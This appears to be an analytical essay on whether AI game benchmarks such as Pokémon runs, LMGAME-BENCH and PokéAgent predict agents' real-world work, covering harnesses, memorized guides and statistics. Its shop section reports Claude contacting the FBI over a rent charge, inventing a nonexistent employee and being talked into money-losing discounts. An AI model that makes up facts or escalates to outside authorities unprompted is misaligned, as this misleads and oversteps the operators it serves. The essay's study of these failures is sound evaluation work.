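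Even when a game score predicts an ability, practicing the game may not improve that ability. Sala and Gobet found that chess players scored half a standard deviation above other people on tests of cognitive ability, which puts the average player ahead of about 69% of non-players. They also looked at whether chess lessons help children. *Your move* reports that across 24 studies, with 2,788 children who learned chess and 2,433 who didn't, the chess group finished 0.34 standard deviations ahead on cognitive and school tests. In the only study that gave the comparison group another new activity, the advantage was 0.10. More studies have examined music lessons, and they show the same pattern, with an advantage of 0.25 over children with no new activity and 0.03 over children with one.

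The likely explanation is that people with greater cognitive ability are more likely to take up chess and play it well. An employer who hired by chess rating would therefore get some bright employees, at least until applicants heard about it and started taking lessons. But practice doesn't always make a test less useful. In a 1989 study that Quiroga and colleagues review, the correlation between scores in the game Space Fortress and scores on an intelligence test rose from 0.28 to 0.68 as the participants practiced. Everyone in that study practiced, though, and the employer's problem is that only some applicants would take lessons.

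### Whether the human evidence applies to machines

All of these studies compared people with other people. Before applying their results to an AI agent, a researcher would have to show that the score means the same thing for agents as it does for people. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the standard definition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

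Here X is the test score, ξ is the target ability, g is the test-taker's group, and F is the distribution of scores. The equation means that test-takers with the same ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to.

A chess engine breaks this rule, and a simple model shows how. Suppose a player's score is

X = α + λξ + ε,

where ξ is the player's general ability to plan, λ is how strongly the score depends on that ability, α is the score of a player who has none of it, and ε is random noise. Among people, λ is positive, because better planners tend to be better at chess. A chess engine has no general ability to plan, so its ξ is zero, but its fast search gives it an enormous α. Anyone who interpreted its score using the human values of α and λ would conclude that it was superhumanly good at organizing office moves. Sühr and colleagues compare this kind of mistake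 to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may well show zero, but that doesn't mean the robot is dead.

Personality test results suggest that human tests don't suit language models especially well, even though the models learned from human writing. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews an experiment in which three language models took a standard questionnaire about five personality traits. The models tended to agree even with statements that contradicted each other, and their answers didn't fall into the same five groups as people's answers. A common check of the test's consistency still gave good results, so a researcher relying on it would have missed the problem.

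Game scores may not have the same problem as questionnaires, because they measure what a model does rather than how it describes itself. But models can reach human-level results in different ways than people do. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such tests, reports that leading reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 matched human accuracy but often relied on shortcut rules that the designers hadn't intended.

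Agents' abilities also aren't correlated the way people's are. METR estimates the length of task that an agent has an even chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a person. For tasks that require using a computer visually, the estimates are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. A person who can complete a software task that takes hours can nearly always find the right button on a web page. Agents that do better in one area may still do better in the other, but nobody can use experience with people to predict an agent's performance on one task from its performance on another.

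A buyer choosing between agents only needs to know whether those with higher game scores usually do better at office moves, whatever the reason. That doesn't require comparing agents with people, but it does require game scores and work results from agents, which the human studies can't provide. Invariance would still matter, because the agents might have earned their scores in different ways. Quiroga and colleagues cite evidence that some game-based tests work equally well for people with a lot of gaming experience and people with little. The same may not be true of two language models if one trained on the game and the other had never seen it.

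### Chollet's case for measuring learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argued that a high score reveals little unless one knows how the player acquired the skill. A strong human chess player must have learned the game, and the ability to learn chess helps people learn many other things. A machine doesn't have to learn the game this way, because its developers can give it as much skill as they like by building in their own knowledge or supplying more training data.

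Chollet illustrated this with a simple program that stores many situations from a video game, each with a suitable action. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and repeats its action. With enough stored examples, it could play any video game well, but it would have almost no ability to handle anything unfamiliar.

OpenAI Five, a specialist system for the team game Dota 2, is a more realistic example. It trained for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat some of the best human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways within days to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

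Chollet therefore proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In outline, the measure is an average, over a chosen range of tasks, of

GD / (P + E),

where GD is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already encountered, P is the relevant knowledge it started with and E is the experience it gained through practice. The full definition also gives more weight to more valuable skills. An agent that succeeds at a very unfamiliar task after little practice gets a high score, while one that succeeds because its developers gave it a million examples gets a low one.

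Chollet wanted tasks that are new to the developers as well as to the system, which is the idea behind the ARC tests, including ARC-AGI-3. By this standard, many game benchmarks are weak tests even if the agent never sees the same level twice, because developers often have access to the program that generates the levels and can produce as much practice material as they want.

Epoch AI uses similar reasoning to defend its board-game test. Its researchers consider learning an obscure game a reasonable proxy for learning on the job, because both require an agent to figure things out from scratch. They also gave agents a guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. Agents with the guide completed 2 to 3.5 more of the 21 objectives than agents without it, and a later, more detailed guide helped more. In Chollet's terms, the guide increased P, so the higher score doesn't show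 that the agents had become better learners. Following a guide well is still useful in office work, because most new employees get one.

Jobs also require people to keep learning for years, but the ARC tests measure learning only within a single episode. *Continual-ARC* (2026) proposes a long series of puzzles instead. The agent gets limited feedback on each puzzle and scores higher if it uses less. The series is meant to show whether the agent has learned a general skill or only memorized an answer, which a single episode can't reveal.

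One of the two speakers in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical problem that tests built on Chollet's definition may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle. A buyer could then have the same trouble with an ARC-AGI-3 score as with a Pokémon score, since an office move isn't an abstract puzzle either.

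If an agent can competently run an office move, the buyer may not care that it learned how from the records of ten thousand earlier moves. Few people choose an accountant by how quickly that person could learn tax law from scratch. Chollet accepts this, writing that performance on a task is the right measure if that task, as originally specified, is all anyone wants the system to do.

That is a good reason to test the agent on office moves, but not on Pokémon. The buyer has no use for skill at Pokémon, so the score is relevant only if the agent earned it through an ability that also helps with the move, such as learning quickly or keeping accurate notes. Even an agent that has handled ten thousand moves needs some ability to adapt, because the elevator may break down on the day.

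Skill at games is also unusually easy to train, because a computer can simulate 45,000 years of Dota 2, while no comparable record exists for a task like moving an office. Chollet cites a finding from research on self-driving cars that even 30 million examples were not enough to teach a system to drive by imitation. The same effort from developers may therefore produce an excellent game player but a mediocre office manager.

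Chollet was writing in 2019 about systems that developers had trained for a single game. Developers train language models on much broader material, which covers office work and programming as well as games. An agent may therefore be good at both Pokémon and office moves because its developers trained it for both. Game scores would then predict results at work, even if they did not measure the ability to learn. A buyer could use that correlation, but it would mislead them about an agent that had extra training on the game alone.

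## Whether a Pokémon result measures the model, its tools or remembered guides

When an agent finishes Pokémon, its success may come partly from the model, partly from the harness people built for it, and partly from game guides in the model's training data. The buyer with the office move would get the same model, but would have no use for a program that finds paths through caves or for memorized cave exits.

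### What a harness does

A Pokémon run is a loop that repeats thousands of times:

1. An emulator, a program that imitates a handheld console, runs the game, and the harness takes a screenshot.
2. The harness usually adds facts from the emulator's memory, such as the name of the town, the player's coordinates and the health of the team. It may also color the walls and open ground differently on the screenshot, or supply a text map of the areas explored so far.
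3. The model receives all this together with its notes and the recent history, and chooses an action.
4. The action may be a few button presses, or a call to a tool such as a pathfinder, which takes a destination and works out the route.
5. The harness carries out the action and the loop starts again. When the history gets too long, the model writes a summary and the harness discards the original.

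Some harnesses also include a critic, a second copy of the model that reviews the play and gives advice when the first copy is stuck.

Most of these parts make up for some weakness in the model. In the spring of 2025, an anonymous experimenter ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Pokémon Red with nearly identical harnesses, and described the results in *Research Notes*. Without a label naming the current location, the models made up a location. With the label, they sometimes argued that it was wrong, until the experimenter explained in the prompt that it came straight from the game's memory. They needed the colored overlay to navigate competently, and even then they tried to walk through tiles marked as walls. The wording of the prompt mattered too. Claude explored a forest maze more systematically after the experimenter told it to do a "depth-first search", a standard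 programming method, although it lost confidence just short of the exit.

Descriptions of a harness can be misleading. The blogger qingze examined nine open-source harnesses in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* and found only one that gave the model nothing but screenshots. Some others were described as showing the model only the screen but also gave it coordinates from the emulator's memory.

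### The public runs

Claude 3.7 Sonnet started the series in early 2025 with Pokémon Red. It earned the third of the game's eight badges, according to michaelyliu6's *Claude Plays Pokemon*, but spent much of its time stuck. GamesRadar+'s *An AI's mission to teach itself Pokemon Red* describes Claude spending dozens of hours in Cerulean City, where the way out leads through a house. Claude got through the house, then jumped off a ledge that put it back in the city. In a later run, it got lost in Mt. Moon more than a hundred times, each time using a Pokémon that can dig to return to the entrance and start again.

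Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a near-identical version of the game, in May 2025, using a richer harness built by Joel Zhang, an engineer unaffiliated with Google. According to The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue*, Gemini had a text map and could hand difficult tasks to two further copies of itself, one instructed to plan routes and the other to solve boulder-pushing puzzles. Zhang also changed the harness during the run. In the project's FAQ, Gemini Plays Pokemon (2025), he said these changes improved Gemini's general decision-making and gave no specific hints, and he asked readers not to treat the run as a benchmark.

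Many viewers nevertheless concluded that Gemini was the better player. In April 2025, *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* reported that Gemini had got much further in about 68,000 actions than Claude had in about 215,000. But *Research Notes* tested both models with nearly the same harness and did not find convincing evidence that Gemini was meaningfully better. Any advantage might have come from something as minor as recognizing a tree that the player has to cut down. These trials were informal and none covered the whole game, but they are the more relevant comparison for anyone choosing between the two models.

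OpenAI's GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in August 2025, in a reported 6,470 steps. Its harness supplied the location, the team's condition and the colors of the map tiles, and GPT-5 built its own small map as it played.

Claude's harness stayed comparatively simple, and Claude progressed slowly. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a post on LessWrong, describes how Claude Opus 4.5 struggled in an office building called Silph Co. The model needed a key card that was lying on the floor, but it treated items on the floor as worthless and often failed to notice them. It took about 50,000 steps to get through the building, compared with 29,000 for the whole game up to that point. A mansion full of switches and barriers took another 112,000. Opus 4.5 then reached Victory Road, the last cave, but could not see the switches that the player has to push boulders onto.

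Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached the same cave in about 30,000 steps and got stuck there for months, for the same reason. Opus 4.7 could see the switches, and it finished the game in May 2026. Its harness had also changed, letting it zoom in on parts of the screen, save screenshots for later and enter more buttons at once. According to the post, the two visual tools were probably not decisive, since Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming in. Opus 4.7 was also lucky that none of its Pokémon knew how to dig, so it could not give up, leave the cave and lose its progress.

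In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, without most of this help. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 beats Pokémon FireRed only using vision*, the model used only raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra game-state information. As qingze points out, Anthropic did not publish the harness, the cost, or the number of steps or attempts.

To check the claim, qingze built a harness of about 800 lines of code. Each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and it could only press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, it summarized the history. It won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. This single run covered only the start of the game, but it makes Anthropic's account more credible. It also clarifies what "only vision" means, since even this minimal harness gave the model a memory.

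### Why the completion times cannot be compared

Steps are measured in different units across these reports. One project may count each button press as a step, while another counts each reply from the model, which can contain several presses. In qingze's runs, Fable 5 pressed 3.3 buttons per turn on average, while a small Qwen model pressed only one in 60% of its turns. Two agents could therefore press the same buttons in the same order and have step counts that differ by a factor of three. A commenter on the LessWrong post suspected that Opus 4.7 had needed more presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress, even though it had taken fewer steps.

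Hours are not a much better measure. Most public projects freeze the game while the model thinks, so the total depends heavily on how fast the company's servers produce text. PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon* gives more than 800 hours for Gemini's run, while Karten and colleagues give 406 hours for the same model and game, probably for a later run. The games also differ in length, with Crystal longer than Red.

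Karten and colleagues proposed describing each system by five parts: the state it receives (S), its tools (T), its memory (M), the feedback on its decisions (F) and any extra training for the task, known as fine-tuning (Φ). The table shows some of the systems as of mid-2025, none of which used fine-tuning.

| System | State | Tools | Memory | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's public run | Screenshot, location, walkable tiles, team | Pathfinder, knowledge base | Summaries in files, knowledge base | Result of each action |
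| GPT's public run | Screenshot, location, team, money, tile colors | Buttons, self-built map | Goal tracker, notepad | Varied |
| Gemini's public run | Screenshot, positions of objects, tile properties | Code, self-made tools, pathfinder | Notepad, map markers | Varied |
| PokéAgent's own system | Screenshot, map, team, bag | Pathfinder, memory and review tools | Knowledge base, history of actions | Separate agents review the play |

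The systems differ in several columns at once, so nobody can tell from the public runs which difference mattered. The scheme also has no column for what the model already knew about the game or for improvements a developer makes to the harness partway through a run.

### PokéAgent's attempt to separate them

The Speedrunning Track of Karten and colleagues' PokéAgent Challenge was a more controlled test. Every team played the same opening section of Pokémon Emerald, divided into 15 milestones, the last of which was defeating the first gym leader. The game kept running while the agent computed its next action, so a slow model lost time.

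Leading models without a harness completed effectively 0% of the route. They wandered, repeated failed actions, or got stuck in dialogue loops. Of the 22 teams with valid entries, 6 finished.

| Player | Method | Time (h:mm:ss) |
|---|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | | 0:18:00 |
| Heatz, first place | Language model, then reinforcement learning | 0:40:13 |
| Hamburg PokéRunners, second place | Reinforcement learning only | 1:14:43 |
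| Average human player | | 1:22:05 |
| Anthonys, third place | Language model with a harness | 1:29:17 |
| Deepest, fifth place | Language model with a harness | 2:04:29 |

Heatz used a language model mainly as a programmer. The model divided the route into subgoals and wrote an automatic check for whether the agent had reached each one. It then wrote a script for each subgoal and revised any that failed. Once the scripts worked, Heatz trained neural networks to imitate them, then improved the networks with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards through trial and error. The networks found shorter routes, learned to skip unnecessary fights, and played the final run. The winning time is therefore good evidence that a language model can help build a specialist system, but little evidence of how well the language model itself plays.

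Anthonys, the best pure language-model entry, also relied on conventional programming. It divided the route into seven phases, each with its own instructions to the model, and used a standard algorithm to find the shortest path across walkable tiles read from the game's memory. Deepest did not give its agent that map but did give it a guidebook, with advice such as choosing a Pokémon that is strong against the first gym leader. Deepest finished in 649 actions, compared with 1,608 for Heatz, but took three times as long, so even under one set of rules the ranking depends on whether one counts actions or minutes.

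The organizers ran five models with the same harness. Gemini 3 Flash was fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also completed the route every time, but took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. This more than threefold difference under the same setup is a reason for caution about public results based on a single run.

One experiment compared a harness built for Pokémon with general-purpose coding tools such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI, which received the same kind of game information and a pathfinder. Models running in the coding tools often misjudged their progress and lost track of the route, although the same models finished it with the Pokémon harness. The difference probably came from how the harnesses organized memory, planning and review. Because they differed in all three, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

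### The same harness helps different models by different amounts

It would be convenient to work out how many points a harness adds and subtract them from the score. This is possible only if the harness helps every model equally. In general, the average score of model i with harness j is

Yᵢⱼ = μ + mᵢ + hⱼ + cᵢⱼ,

where μ is the overall average, mᵢ is the model's contribution, hⱼ is the harness's contribution, and cᵢⱼ is the part that depends on the combination. Subtracting hⱼ leaves the model's contribution only when cᵢⱼ is zero.

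*LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) has the data to check this. It tested 13 models on Super Mario Bros., Tetris, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Candy Crush, the number puzzle 2048 and the courtroom drama Ace Attorney. Testers could switch its harness on or off. One part of the harness described the screen in text, for instance by listing the coordinates of each box and wall, and another recorded recent moves and lessons from them. Without the harness, 60% of the runs by models that accept images beat random play, while 86.7% of runs with it did.

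The harness helped very unevenly, as these average scores for two of the models show:

| Game and model | Without harness | With harness | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| Sokoban, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2048, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120.5 | 117.3 | 100.4 |
| 2048, Llama 4 Maverick | 44.6 | 106.0 | 100.4 |

In Sokoban, the harness widened the gap between the models from 1.0 to 4.3 because Gemini could use the coordinates and Llama could not. In 2048, it narrowed the gap from about 76 points to 11 because it raised Llama's score, which had been far below chance, and did not improve Gemini's. The harness's effect depended on the model, so cᵢⱼ is clearly not zero. A buyer who wants to know how much of a score is due to the model may therefore find no single answer.

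The module that wrote down lessons used OpenAI's o3 whichever model was playing, as did the module that described the screen in Super Mario Bros. and Ace Attorney. A weak model's score with the harness therefore partly reflected o3's ability. But the harness also made the benchmark better at ranking models, since a test can't rank them if most do no better than chance. It also revealed planning ability that difficulty reading the screen had hidden. With the text description alone, o4-mini's average in Sokoban rose from 1.3 to 5.3, while the memory module alone made no difference.

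### What the model already knew

A model without tools can still draw on what it learned in training. qingze's harness included an instruction to Fable 5, in capital letters, not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games. But just after choosing its first Pokémon, the model wrote that it would have to collect a package called Oak's Parcel from a shop in the next city. The game first mentioned the package 141 turns later. Much later, the model recognized an ordinary opponent by a remark about shorts and tried to recall which Pokémon that character uses first.

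The LessWrong post on Opus 4.7 reports that Claude and Gemini both routinely used remembered facts about the game, such as the order of the story and roughly where exits were. Gemini got further than an early Claude because it remembered that the way out of one city was behind a tree on the east side. Since every major model was trained on walkthroughs, completing Pokémon Red is weak evidence that a model can work out where to go without them.

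But knowing a guide isn't enough to follow it. In *Research Notes*, all three models knew that the player meets Professor Oak in the tall grass north of the first town, yet they mistook a laboratory assistant for him and used hundreds of actions trying to advance the conversation. Sometimes the models' memory misled them. In later Pokémon games, the healing center has a red roof and the shop a blue one, so in a city where every roof is blue, each new model at first mistook the healing center for the shop. Karten and colleagues argue that using knowledge of Pokémon to make thousands of good decisions is quite different from reciting it, which is the usual worry about contamination. The long failures of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 support this argument, since both models had read the guides.

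*LMGAME-BENCH* tried to measure the effect of memorization in Ace Attorney, in which the player is a defense lawyer who looks for contradictions in testimony. Fans have published transcripts of the whole game. The researchers asked 11 models to write out the evidence lists and cross-examinations from the first two cases, then scored how closely each answer resembled the real text with a text-comparison program. Models that reproduced the script more closely also tended to do better in the game, with a correlation of 0.77.

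That correlation could have arisen even if no model recited the script during play, because a more capable model may both remember more and reason better. Individual results also varied considerably. The output of OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet resembled the script about equally, but o1 scored 26 in the game and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6.

The researchers then replaced names with neutral labels such as "Evidence A", paraphrased the background and the key contradictions, told the models to forget the game, and required them to give reasons for each action. The correlation between resemblance and score fell to 0.62 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.19). *LMGAME-BENCH* concludes that the correlation disappeared, but 0.62 is still substantial. The p-value is consistent with a sample of six models, for which the original correlation had been 0.87. With all 11 models, a correlation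 of 0.62 would have had a p-value of about 0.04, below the usual 0.05 threshold. The masking probably helped, but six models are too few to show that memory no longer mattered.

A more direct approach is to use a game the model has never read about. *The Brave Wanderer*, by qingze, tested Fable 5 on the fan-made game Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, in a Chinese translation released in January 2026. The model had the same harness and 2,000-turn limit as in FireRed.

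| | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, in hours of human play | 2.5 to 3 | About 0.7 to 1 |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Text the model produced (tokens) | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Uses of the word "blocked" | 264 | 905 |

Fable 5 made about a third as much progress in the unfamiliar game. It learned the menus, won a rematch after writing a plan for it, and kept a list of dead ends. But it walked past a healing center early on, and when a quest later sent it there, it didn't realize it had already passed the place. It used the word "blocked" 3.4 times as many times as in FireRed, but that count exaggerates the difference somewhat because the model also wrote more. Per thousand tokens, it used the word about twice as often.

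One run of each game can't establish how much the guides helped, and qingze acknowledges that the new game's first maze is much harder than FireRed's opening town. The new game also reuses a warehouse from FireRed that the model remembered. An earlier attempt at Pokémon Crystal is even harder to interpret. Fable 5 failed three times to cross one of the first roads, which qingze attributes to a vaguer memory of that game, but plenty of guides to Crystal exist, and other models have finished it with richer harnesses. A cleaner experiment, proposed by qingze, would rearrange FireRed's map without changing its graphics or rules. A model that navigates by sight should then do about as well as before, while one that relies on remembered directions should do worse.

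For now, a finished game of FireRed is good evidence that the agent can keep a long task going, manage its supplies and recover from mistakes, since no guide can do those things for it. It is much weaker evidence that the agent can find out what needs doing, because a remembered guide could have told it. A lot of office work also comes with a known procedure, and a model has presumably read many checklists for moving an office. But it won't have read the details of a particular move, such as where the landlord keeps the key to the loading dock, and would have to find those out itself.

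### The case for counting the harness

Some people would object to removing tools because companies use agents that keep notes, run programs and search files. A score earned without these tools doesn't measure how well such an agent would work. Zhang's stated aim was to see how far Gemini could get with the right tools, which an engineer at a company would also want to know.

This is right, but the buyer needs a score for the model together with the harness that would do the office move. That harness and the Pokémon one would both include notes and summaries, but only the Pokémon one would include a boulder-puzzle solver, a list of walkable tiles and a guidebook to Pokémon Emerald. The coding tools in Karten and colleagues' experiment were closer to what a company would install, and the models got lost when using them.

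The score also doesn't show what the people who improve a harness contribute. When Zhang noticed a weakness in Gemini's play and changed the software, Zhang supplied the diagnosis. Many companies hire engineers to do the same for their office agents, but they then pay for the engineer as well as the agent. An agent that improved its own tools would deserve more of the credit, as GPT-5 does for the map it built.

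A fixed, general-purpose harness gives the fairest comparison between models, although it can still suit one model better than another. Anthropic reports that file-based memory improved Fable 5's performance in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Claude Opus 4.8's. A test without that memory would have underestimated the difference between the two models for any job in which the agent can keep notes.

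## Whether game scores predict other benchmarks and real work

The buyer with the office move could settle much of this with a spreadsheet listing each agent's game score, its results on question tests and how well it did on real projects. Researchers have collected the first two for a modest number of models, but the data on real projects is mostly missing.

### Games and question tests

The researchers behind *LMGAME-BENCH* took eight models from 2024 and 2025 and collected their results on 20 established benchmarks, which covered factual knowledge, physics, mathematics, code, vision, language and puzzles. They then compared these results with the models' game scores, using Spearman's rank correlation:

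ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's rank in the game and its rank on the other test. The result is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both tests, −1 if the orders are opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers left out Super Mario Bros. because its scores varied too much from run to run.

The models' ranking in Sokoban closely matched their rankings in mathematics and coding. Candy Crush scores also correlated with coding, Tetris and 2048 scores with pattern puzzles, and scores in the courtroom game Ace Attorney with a language test. Most of these pairings make sense. Sokoban requires thinking several moves ahead, and Ace Attorney consists of hundreds of lines of dialogue. But five games and 20 benchmarks give 100 correlations. With eight models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant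 at the usual 5% level, and about five of the 100 would do so by chance even if the games and benchmarks were unrelated.

The researchers also tried to predict each game's ranking from scores on five categories of question tests: language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding. They used a linear model, which is a weighted sum of the category scores plus a constant.

| Game | Two heaviest weights | Correlation of predicted and actual ranking |
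|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Coding, mathematics | 0.93 |
| Candy Crush | Physics, coding | 0.86 |
| Ace Attorney | Language, mathematics | 0.85 |
| Tetris | Coding, mathematics | 0.83 |
| Super Mario Bros. | Physics, mathematics | 0.30 |
| 2048 | Mathematics, physics | 0.25 |

The high figures are weaker evidence than they look because the formula has six adjustable numbers (five weights and a constant), and the researchers apparently fitted it to only eight models and judged the fit on the same eight. In an ordinary regression of this size, five columns of random numbers would explain 5/7 of the variation on average, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. None of the published weights is negative, which suggests that the method didn't allow negative weights and so was less able to fit noise. Even so, a fairer test would fit the weights on some models and predict the rankings of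 others.

The poor fit for 2048 may be due to noise in the scores. With the harness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick all averaged between 106 and 108.2, while the standard deviation between runs of the same model was 3.5 to 5.8 points. The order of these three models was therefore close to random, and results on other benchmarks could not have predicted it.

### Pokémon battles and BenchPress

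Karten and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion about Pokémon. They started from BenchPress, a table of results for 83 models on 49 benchmarks. Most of the table follows a simple pattern. If each model gets two numbers, aᵢ₁ and aᵢ₂, and each benchmark gets two numbers, bⱼ₁ and bⱼ₂, then the score of model i on benchmark j is roughly

sᵢⱼ ≈ aᵢ₁bⱼ₁ + aᵢ₂bⱼ₂.

These two dimensions account for more than 90% of the variation in scores. Scores on five of the benchmarks are enough to predict scores on the other 44 to within about seven points, so most of the tests are largely redundant.

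Karten and colleagues then added a column for Pokémon battles, which gave the estimated chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent for 16 of the 83 models. The two dimensions that explained 91% of the variation in the standard benchmarks explained only 27% of the variation in battle scores. Ignoring minus signs, the rank correlation between battle scores and a standard benchmark averaged 0.45, and the highest was 0.77. Several models that did very well on standard tests did very badly in battles, and some did the reverse. The researchers concluded that battling is almost unrelated to the standard tests and measures abilities such as strategic reasoning with hidden information.

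"Nearly orthogonal" is too strong. If battles were unrelated to the other tests, the average size of the correlation across 16 models would be about 0.21 by chance, less than half of what the researchers found. The gap between 91% and 27% is also partly due to the method, because the 49 standard benchmarks largely determine the two dimensions and a single game hardly affects them. The 0.77 correlation probably overstates the link, though, because it is the highest of 49, and the highest is usually partly due to chance.

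These scores also come from short battles rather than the long playthrough of Pokémon Emerald. The case for using games as benchmarks depends mainly on long play, so the correlations are only indirect evidence for or against it.

### What eight or sixteen models can show

A correlation from a small sample comes with a wide margin of error. The usual way to calculate it, which is approximate for rank correlations, first converts the correlation r to

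z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

then takes z ± 1.96/√(n − 3), and finally converts both ends back. For a single correlation of 0.45, the 95% interval depends on the number of models as follows.

| Number of models | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.45 |
|---|---|
| 8 | −0.37 to 0.88 |
| 16 | −0.06 to 0.77 |
| 83 | 0.26 to 0.61 |
| 250 | 0.35 to 0.54 |

With 16 models, the true figure could be close to zero or high enough to make the game redundant. The calculation also assumes that the models are independent, but models from the same family, such as Claude or GPT, share much of their training, so these 16 probably provide less evidence than 16 independent models would.

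Progress over time can also create a correlation between unrelated abilities, because newer models are better at most things. If game scores and exam scores each correlate at 0.7 with release date, they will correlate at 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7) with each other even if date is the only thing they have in common. That correlation would not help a buyer, who usually chooses among models released within a few months of one another. The relevant figure is the correlation that remains after controlling for release date.

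A low correlation is no easier to interpret. The game may demand an ability that other tests miss, as Karten and colleagues think, or its scores may be noisy. Random error in either test lowers the correlation between them according to

r_observed = r_true × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2),

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that isn't random. If the game's reliability is 0.5 and the exam's is 0.9, a true correlation of 0.67 will show up as 0.45. Running every model through the game again would help to separate the two explanations. If the game measures something stable, the models should finish in much the same order the second time. Even then, it might be something peculiar to Pokémon, such as a good memory for which moves work on which opponents. The case for a broader ability would be stronger if the same models also did unexpectedly well in another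 game with hidden information, such as poker.

### What a game has to add

*LMGAME-BENCH* presents its games as combinations of familiar abilities, while Karten and colleagues present battles as a test of something the familiar benchmarks miss. Neither property alone makes a game score useful to the buyer, who can already look up exam results for free. The buyer needs to know how much the score improves the prediction of an outcome beyond what existing tests provide, which psychologists call incremental validity.

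Let R² be the share of the variation in work results that a prediction explains. The incremental validity of a game is then R² with both the question tests and the game, minus R² with the question tests alone. If q is the correlation between question scores and work, g the correlation between game scores and work, and c the correlation between the two tests, the two together explain

R² = (q² + g² − 2qgc) / (1 − c²).

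The values below are invented because nobody knows the real ones. In each case, scores on the question tests correlate at 0.6 with performance on real work, so on their own they explain 36% of the variation in that performance.

| Correlation of game with work (g) | Correlation of game with question tests (c) | Explained by question tests alone | Explained by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 36% | 37% |
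| 0.50 | 0.45 | 36% | 43% |
| 0.27 | 0.45 | 36% | 36% |

A game that closely tracks the exams adds almost nothing to a prediction of work, even though the game itself correlates fairly well with work. A game that differs more from the exams can add a useful amount. The game in the last row differs just as much but adds nothing, because its correlation with work comes entirely from what it shares with the exams. The result for Pokémon battles fits either of the last two rows, and only data on work could show which one applies.

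Epoch AI publishes a chart that could be half of such a test. It plots each model's score in the board game Earthborne Rangers against the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and shows the game score the index predicts. If the game has incremental validity, models that score above the prediction should do better at work than the index suggests, and models that score below it should do worse.

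### A simulated shop and a real one

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, helped run both a simulated business and a real one. Its *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day in rent. It had to find products, e-mail suppliers, set prices and restock the machine, and its score was its net worth. Sales followed a formula based on price and other factors, such as the weather.

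Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But some of every model's runs failed, usually after the model misread a delivery date or forgot an order. In one run, Claude wrongly concluded that its business had failed and tried to close it. When the $2 daily charge continued, Claude reported it to the FBI as a cybercrime. The failures had no clear connection to when the model's memory filled up.

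In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). Claude was good at finding suppliers, as the simulation had suggested it would be. It also lost touch with reality, much as models had in the simulation. It described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and the next day it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

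Even so, the shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800, mainly because of its customers. Employees talked Claude into giving them discount codes and free items. After one asked for a tungsten cube and others joined in, Claude bought a stock of metal cubes and sold them at a loss. It also did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15. Vending-Bench's simulated customers could only buy or not buy, so the benchmark could not test whether an agent could refuse a persuasive customer.

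This was a single real run, with a different model and harness from those behind the $2,218 average. Later in 2025, newer models with better tools, including a procedure for checking costs before quoting a price, made the shop mostly profitable. Still, a simulated vending machine resembles a real shop much more closely than Pokémon resembles an office move, and the simulation did not reveal the weakness that lost the shop the most money. A less similar game such as Diplomacy might have revealed it, because players spend much of their time trying to talk one another into bad deals.

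### Measuring the work itself

To test whether game scores predict real work, researchers also need a good measure of that work. Several exist, and the same generation of agents looks much more capable on some than on others.

METR's time horizon is the best known. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to an agent's results on a set of mostly software tasks:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

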